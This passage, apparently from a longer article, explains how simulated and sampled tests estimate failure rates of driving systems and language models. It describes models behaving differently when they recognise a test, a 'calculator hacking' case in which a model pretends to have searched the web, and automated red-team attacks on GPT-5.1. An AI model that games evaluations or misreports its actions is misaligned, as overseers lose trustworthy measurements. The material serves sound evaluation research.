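If a simulator is easier than reality, it misses real failures and creates false confidence. If it produces failures that would not happen on the road, engineers waste time on false alarms. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, their review of 235 studies.

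*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) directly compared simulated tests with tests on a track, in an early experiment using a real car running Apollo. The researchers built a simulated copy of a Californian test track and generated 1,294 versions of one scenario, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the middle of crossing. About 2% of the simulated tests were unsafe, with the centres of the car and the pedestrian coming within 2.5 metres of each other. The researchers then ran seven of the tests on the real track, two to five times each, with a pedestrian dummy.

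| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. Simulation was clearly useful for choosing track tests, since unsafe situations were rare and setting up the track took eight people half a day. But eight runs are too few to estimate the rate of transfer precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine-tenths.

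Tests that wrongly passed in simulation may have been the larger problem. One test had a safe closest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation but only 1.94 metres on the track. If one in 15 of all the safe simulated tests would be unsafe on the track, that would be about 85 unsafe tests, compared with 16 among those the simulator had flagged. The real number is probably much lower, because the researchers chose three of the safe tests for being close to failures. Still, a small error rate among passes can matter more than a large one among failures, because there are so many more passes.

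Some of the gap came from the track equipment, such as a dummy that someone had to start by hand when a timer ran out. Fremont and colleagues therefore put the timings they had measured on the track back into the simulator. On a scale that combines errors in position and timing, the simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst point, compared with about 1 to 4 between repeated simulations of the same test. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly account for a slight slope.

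In a more recent trial, Liu and colleagues also used a real vehicle, recreating two of their generated scenarios on a closed road and running each 15 times. The vehicle did not react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle in 11 runs, and did not change course for an oncoming scooter in 9. The scenarios can therefore be difficult for a real vehicle, but the trial does not show that failures in simulation carry over to real driving, because the simulations had tested other driving systems.

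Even two simulators often produce different results for the same scenario. *SimFusion* ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but in most of those matches the car passed. The car failed in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper's text and its detailed figures conflict over which simulator missed more failures, but either way, no more than about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other.

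SimFusion trains a classifier to predict in which scenarios a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. It runs those scenarios in the fast simulator and the rest in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and all the failures it found also occurred in the detailed simulator. However, when the researchers later reran some scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 16% to 20% failed in the detailed one. They did not check any failures on the road.

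*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* repeats each failing test several times in two simulators and compares the failure rates. This filters out failures that are intermittent or that only one simulator produces. It still keeps failures caused by an error that both simulators share, and it may discard a real failure that only one can reproduce.

Few studies on closing the gap between simulation and the road measure how safely and reliably the car drives, which is what testers most need to know. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 107 compared sensor data or perception, such as how well a program detects objects in simulated images. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 8 reported pass rates or how often the system had to hand over control. Better images may help, but they do not guarantee that a car will pass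 and fail the same tests in simulation as on the road.

### Realistic tests for language models

A plausibility filter rejects prompts that look unlike ordinary writing. One common filter uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word or piece of a word. If each has a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10. If each has a probability of 0.1%, it is 1,000. A filter with a limit between the two would reject the second text, which might be a string of random characters.

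Low perplexity shows only that the text is fluent. A perplexity filter can accept a carefully written request that no customer would make, and may reject a real message full of typing errors. A strict filter would have removed some of the BMW researchers' most realistic requests, which imitated the errors of real speech.

Testers can also compare their prompts with real conversations by training a classifier to tell the two apart. If it does no better than chance on equal numbers of each, the tests resemble real use in every way the classifier can detect. This method has the same weakness as comparing cars with recorded traffic, because past conversations may contain few of the dangerous cases and none of the uses people have yet to invent.

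When testers replay a real conversation with a new model, the recorded user cannot react to what the new model writes, which is another problem familiar from driving. After the model's first reply, the user's recorded messages may no longer make sense. Testers can avoid this by judging only the next reply or by having another model play the user, but in the second case they need to check that the imitation user is realistic.

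Failures found with simulated tools may not be reproducible with real ones. GPT-Red practised its attacks on the office vending machine in simulation, and they then worked on the real agent. That was one agent in one office, so it doesn't show how often attacks practised in simulation work on real agents.

### When the model recognises the test

A language model may also notice that it is being tested. Clues could include an invented company with an unlikely name, or a series of emails that all lead towards one forbidden action. If the model behaves differently when it notices, the test results will be misleading. The measured failure rate is

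(1 − r) × f + r × g

where r is the share of tests that the model recognises, f is its failure rate when it does not recognise a test, and g is its failure rate when it does. Suppose the model fails 2% of the time when it believes a situation is real, never fails when it suspects a test, and recognises 40% of tests. The campaign will measure a failure rate of 1.2%. If the model also mistakes 5% of similar real situations for tests, its failure rate in those situations will be 1.9%.

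A test campaign can also produce false alarms, because a model may treat a request as only an exercise and agree to something it would refuse to do for a real user.

Testers can use three methods to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may notice without writing it down. They can ask the model to sort test conversations from real ones, which shows whether it can tell them apart but not whether it behaves differently. Or they can run each test with and without a detail that may reveal it is a test, and compare the results. This measures the effect on behaviour directly, but only for details the testers have thought of.

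A learned adversary may make this problem better or worse. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the adversary gets no reward from obvious tests and should learn to write more convincing ones. If the model is more likely to misbehave when it takes a situation to be an exercise, the adversary should learn to make its tests look like exercises. The attack success rate could rise in either case, so a rise would not show which one is happening.

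### When somebody wants the system to fail

Realism matters less when someone is deliberately attacking the system. An attacker who finds an input that would occur by chance once in a billion conversations can send it as often as they like. Someone who knows about the attacks that imitated GPT-5.1's own reasoning could use them, even though they are nothing like what an ordinary customer would write. An attacker's program could also easily send 400 versions of a complaint in an hour, which a customer is unlikely to do.

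It would therefore be a mistake to reject such tests as implausible for any system that strangers can reach. It is more useful to ask whether an attacker has the access, time and knowledge to carry out the attack, which a threat model describes. An attack that needs a million queries may be impractical if the service blocks users after a hundred. The other three tests of realism still apply, because an attacker cannot send text through a field that only the company controls or exploit a fault that exists only in the test harness. If no possible reply would be correct, the instructions need fixing whether or not anyone attacks.

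Cars can have attackers too, such as somebody who steps in front of a driverless taxi to make it stop. But someone who wants to cause a crash can often do so in ways no driving system could prevent, so whether a crash could have been avoided matters more in driving. Engineers also have to consider how a fix will affect ordinary driving. Nie and colleagues warn that training on extremely unlikely behaviour could make a car too cautious. The systems trained against CAT crashed less but left the road more often.

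Engineers can keep the failures found by implausible tests but handle them separately. They can use these tests to look for security weaknesses, then check that any fix does not make the system perform worse in realistic tests.

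## What does a campaign say about how often a system will fail?

A campaign shows how often a system will fail in use only if its tests match the conditions of use, or if engineers know how much the tests differ from them and can correct for the difference. Most campaigns that search for failures meet neither requirement. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates the task of estimating how often rare outputs occur from that of exploring what they look like.

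### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose engineers draw N independent tests at random from the conditions of use, and the system fails a share p of such tests. All N tests pass with probability (1 − p)^N. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean campaign, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

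p ≈ 3/N

If the true failure rate were above 3/N, a campaign of N tests would have less than a 5% chance of finding no failures. So when a campaign finds none, 3/N is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%.

Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, according to crash records cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. A driving system would need to drive a million representative miles without a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than they are. Estimating its crash rate to within 30% of the true value, with 90% confidence, would take about 30 crashes, or 10 million miles for a system as safe as a human driver.

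The bound also holds only if the tests are independent and the oracle is reliable. Three thousand altered copies of one PDF file are not independent tests. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2%.

Weighted constraints usually generate inputs in different proportions from real use. The OpenTitan engineers put only 2% of the weight on extreme addresses. Suppose those addresses made up half of all requests in use. A campaign of 3,000 tests without a failure would include about 60 extreme addresses, which is only enough to bound the failure rate on such addresses at 5%. The overall failure rate in use could then be about 2.5%, or 25 times the 0.1% bound that the formula gives for 3,000 tests. If the constraints exclude a condition that occurs in use, the campaign gives no bound on failures in that condition.

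### Why coverage and attack success rates are not failure rates

Reaching every item on a functional coverage list does not bound the failure rate either. Suppose one item accounts for 90% of real use and only one test reaches it. If that test passes, it rules out only failure rates above 95% for that item, but the campaign can still have full coverage.

A learned adversary that finds nothing gives no such bound, because it does not draw its tests from the conditions of use. It may have used its budget in the wrong place, as MORLOT did when it kept trying to cause collisions with fixed objects. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimising for failures may miss a behaviour that users will encounter, or find one too rare to come up in practice.

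An attack success rate depends on the attacker, the goals, the judge and the number of attempts. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the competition scenarios against GPT-5.1, but the share of GPT-5.1's users who would encounter a successful attack also depends on how many people attack the model and how skilled they are. Comparing two attack success rates can also be misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on measurements that are not comparable or do not measure what they should.

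*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) compares two ways of predicting whether various kinds of forbidden content will become more or less common when a new model replaces an old one. For kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, predictions based on deliberately difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, got the direction right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Predictions based on a representative sample of ordinary conversations got it right 92% of the time.

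### Correcting for the choice of tests

Importance sampling lets engineers test dangerous situations more often than they occur and still estimate the failure rate in use. Each failure counts in proportion to how likely that test is in use, compared with how likely it was in the campaign:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum of P(x)/q(x) over all failing tests x

Here P(x) is the probability of test x in use and q(x) is its probability in the campaign.

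Suppose dangerous cut-ins make up 0.5% of all cut-ins in traffic, and engineers raise their share to 50% of tests. Each dangerous cut-in is then 100 times too common, so a failure in one counts as 1/100. If 1,000 tests produce 50 failures, all in dangerous cut-ins, the estimate is

(50 × 1/100) / 1,000 = 0.05%

The uncorrected share of failing tests is 5%. Random sampling from traffic would have needed about 100,000 tests to find 50 failures.

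The ordinary cut-ins still matter because they make up 99.5% of traffic but only 50% of tests, so a failure in one would count as 1.99 failures. A single ordinary failure would add 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, four times as much as all 50 dangerous failures together. The 500 ordinary tests had no failures, but that only puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate for ordinary cut-ins. Lowering the bound to 0.05% would take about 6,000 ordinary tests without a failure.

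If the campaign never samples some type of failure, the estimate will be too low. Suppose another 0.1% of real cut-ins involve a motorcycle and end in failure, but the generator never produces motorcycles. The true rate is then 0.15%, but the estimate stays at 0.05% however many tests the engineers run. The formula is correct on average only if q(x) is above zero for every failure that can occur in use.

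Sampling a failure type too rarely causes a different problem. If the motorcycle failures come up once in a million tests, each counts as 1,000. A campaign of 10,000 tests has a 99% chance of missing them all. If it includes one, that failure adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, 100 times the correct amount. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the campaign finds more failures overall.

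Engineers also need to know how likely each situation is in real use. If they assume that dangerous cut-ins make up 0.5% of traffic but the real figure is 1%, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more tests will not reveal the mistake. Adaptive stress testing depends on the same kind of probability model. For an evolutionary search, even q(x) is hard to work out, because the chance of generating a test depends on the results of all the earlier ones.

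### An adversary trained to estimate crash rates

Most learned adversaries are rewarded for causing failures. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues instead trained one to make importance sampling more precise. In their simulation, the cars around the vehicle under test normally follow a model of human driving based on recordings. At critical moments, the program picks the car that poses the greatest danger, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, while the others keep driving normally.

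Changing so little keeps the weights manageable. The weight of a drive is the product of P/q for every choice made during it. If an adversary made 20 choices, each twice as likely under the adversary as in real traffic, the drive would have a weight of about one in a million. Weights would then vary so much that a few drives could dominate the estimate.

A drive without a crash earns a reward of 0. A drive that ends in a crash earns

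r = −W₁ × W₂

where W₁ is the weight of the drive under the adversary being trained, and W₂ is its weight under the program that collects the training data. The adversary therefore loses most from crashes that it makes too unlikely compared with real traffic. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate.

When the adversary collected its own training data, it learned to underestimate the crash rate. Once it stopped trying a manoeuvre, its data no longer included the crashes that manoeuvre would have caused, so it received no penalty for missing them. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the data with a separate program that stayed the same throughout training and chose the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments. They also trained only on moments when the other cars' actions could affect the outcome. In a related experiment, this filtering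 removed 99.3% of the data, and the adversary learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

The table shows how many tests were needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Learned adversary | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
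| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, 0.32% of drives with the adversary ended in a crash, compared with one in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Using the adversary's success rate as the failure rate would have overstated it by a factor of 20,000. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes, within the precision of the experiment.

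The speed-ups do not count the computation needed to train the adversary, although Feng and colleagues reused it on a second driving model without retraining and still got a speed-up of about 1,000 times. The track experiments combined a real car with virtual traffic and used a simplified model of human driving, so they do not give the car's crash rate on real roads. The tests varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles but did not estimate the effect of conditions such as weather. The results agree with those from ordinary simulated traffic, which shows that the weighting works, but they are only as realistic as that traffic.

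Several of the same researchers later tried to make that traffic more realistic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they gave simulated drivers a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusted the chances of different errors until the crashes resembled real crash statistics. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. This close match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the researchers had tuned the model to match crash frequencies.

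Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, about 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce 30 crashes, so accelerated testing is hardly necessary. The researchers gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them.

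The researchers tested Autoware's basic driving skills separately. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, 79% of the runs ended in a collision. They deliberately chose more of the risky cases and did not correct for this, so 79% is not an estimate of the crash rate. They used the tests to decide whether Autoware had each skill and to examine how cautiously it drove and why.

### Estimating rare failures of language models

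The most direct way to estimate a language model's failure rate is to test it on real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply from each and had a newer model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the conversations were a representative sample, the share of bad replies was an estimate of the failure rate.

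OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that rates had stayed the same since the previous model, although they did better for behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

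OpenAI says this method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as importance sampling does.

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, the model answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

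To estimate these small probabilities, they changed the model's internal signals to make it less safe and sampled replies from the changed version. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the changed version. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals. Also, even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

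*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure using only the model's replies. The method breaks the failure into a series of more common steps. To estimate how often replies exceed a length limit, for example, it could keep the 10% of random prompts that produced the longest replies, generate new prompts from that group, and repeat. If half of the prompts produce replies over the limit after four such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.5, or 0.005%. The method can work with as few as 200 tests. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results do not estimate how often a failure will occur in use.

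*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea within each reply. The method uses the model's internal signals to identify partial replies that seem likely to end in a failure, and devotes more of its samples to continuing them.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the tests at all. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. In a larger set of queries, the highest elicitation probability will usually be higher. They convert each probability p into a score,

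ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. The table shows an invented example.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
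| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, only 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

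Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword. Their average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the queries users send after deployment come from the same distribution. Another language model wrote the queries in these experiments, so the results do not measure how often real users would cause a failure. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample, while popular models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale but could not test it.

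### What still works when attackers adapt

Attackers change what they send when a defence blocks them, so the probability of a given input, P(x), is not fixed. Replayed conversations, forecasts from past queries and importance sampling over inputs therefore cannot estimate how often attacks will succeed. They can still estimate failure rates among ordinary users as long as usage stays similar. But ordinary behaviour can also change in response to a system. If drivers learn that driverless cars always give way, they may cut in more often, which would make importance weights based on their earlier driving wrong.

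Angell and colleagues' method still works for any particular prompt, because the probability of a harmful reply doesn't depend on who sends the prompt. If that probability is one in 10,000, an attacker who sends the prompt 100 times has a 1% chance of success, and one who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance. A developer can use this calculation to decide how many attempts to allow, but it doesn't limit the risk from an attacker who rewrites the prompt.

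The 3/N bound can also apply to a fixed attacker. Suppose a team draws 300 goals at random from a defined list and runs the same attacker on each, with the same budget and no memory of earlier attempts. If every attempt fails, the team can be 95% confident that this attacker would succeed on less than 1% of the goals on the list. The attacker can adapt while working on a goal, because each whole attempt counts as one test. The bound does not cover a different attacker or a larger budget, and if the attacker gets more training, the team has to run the tests again.
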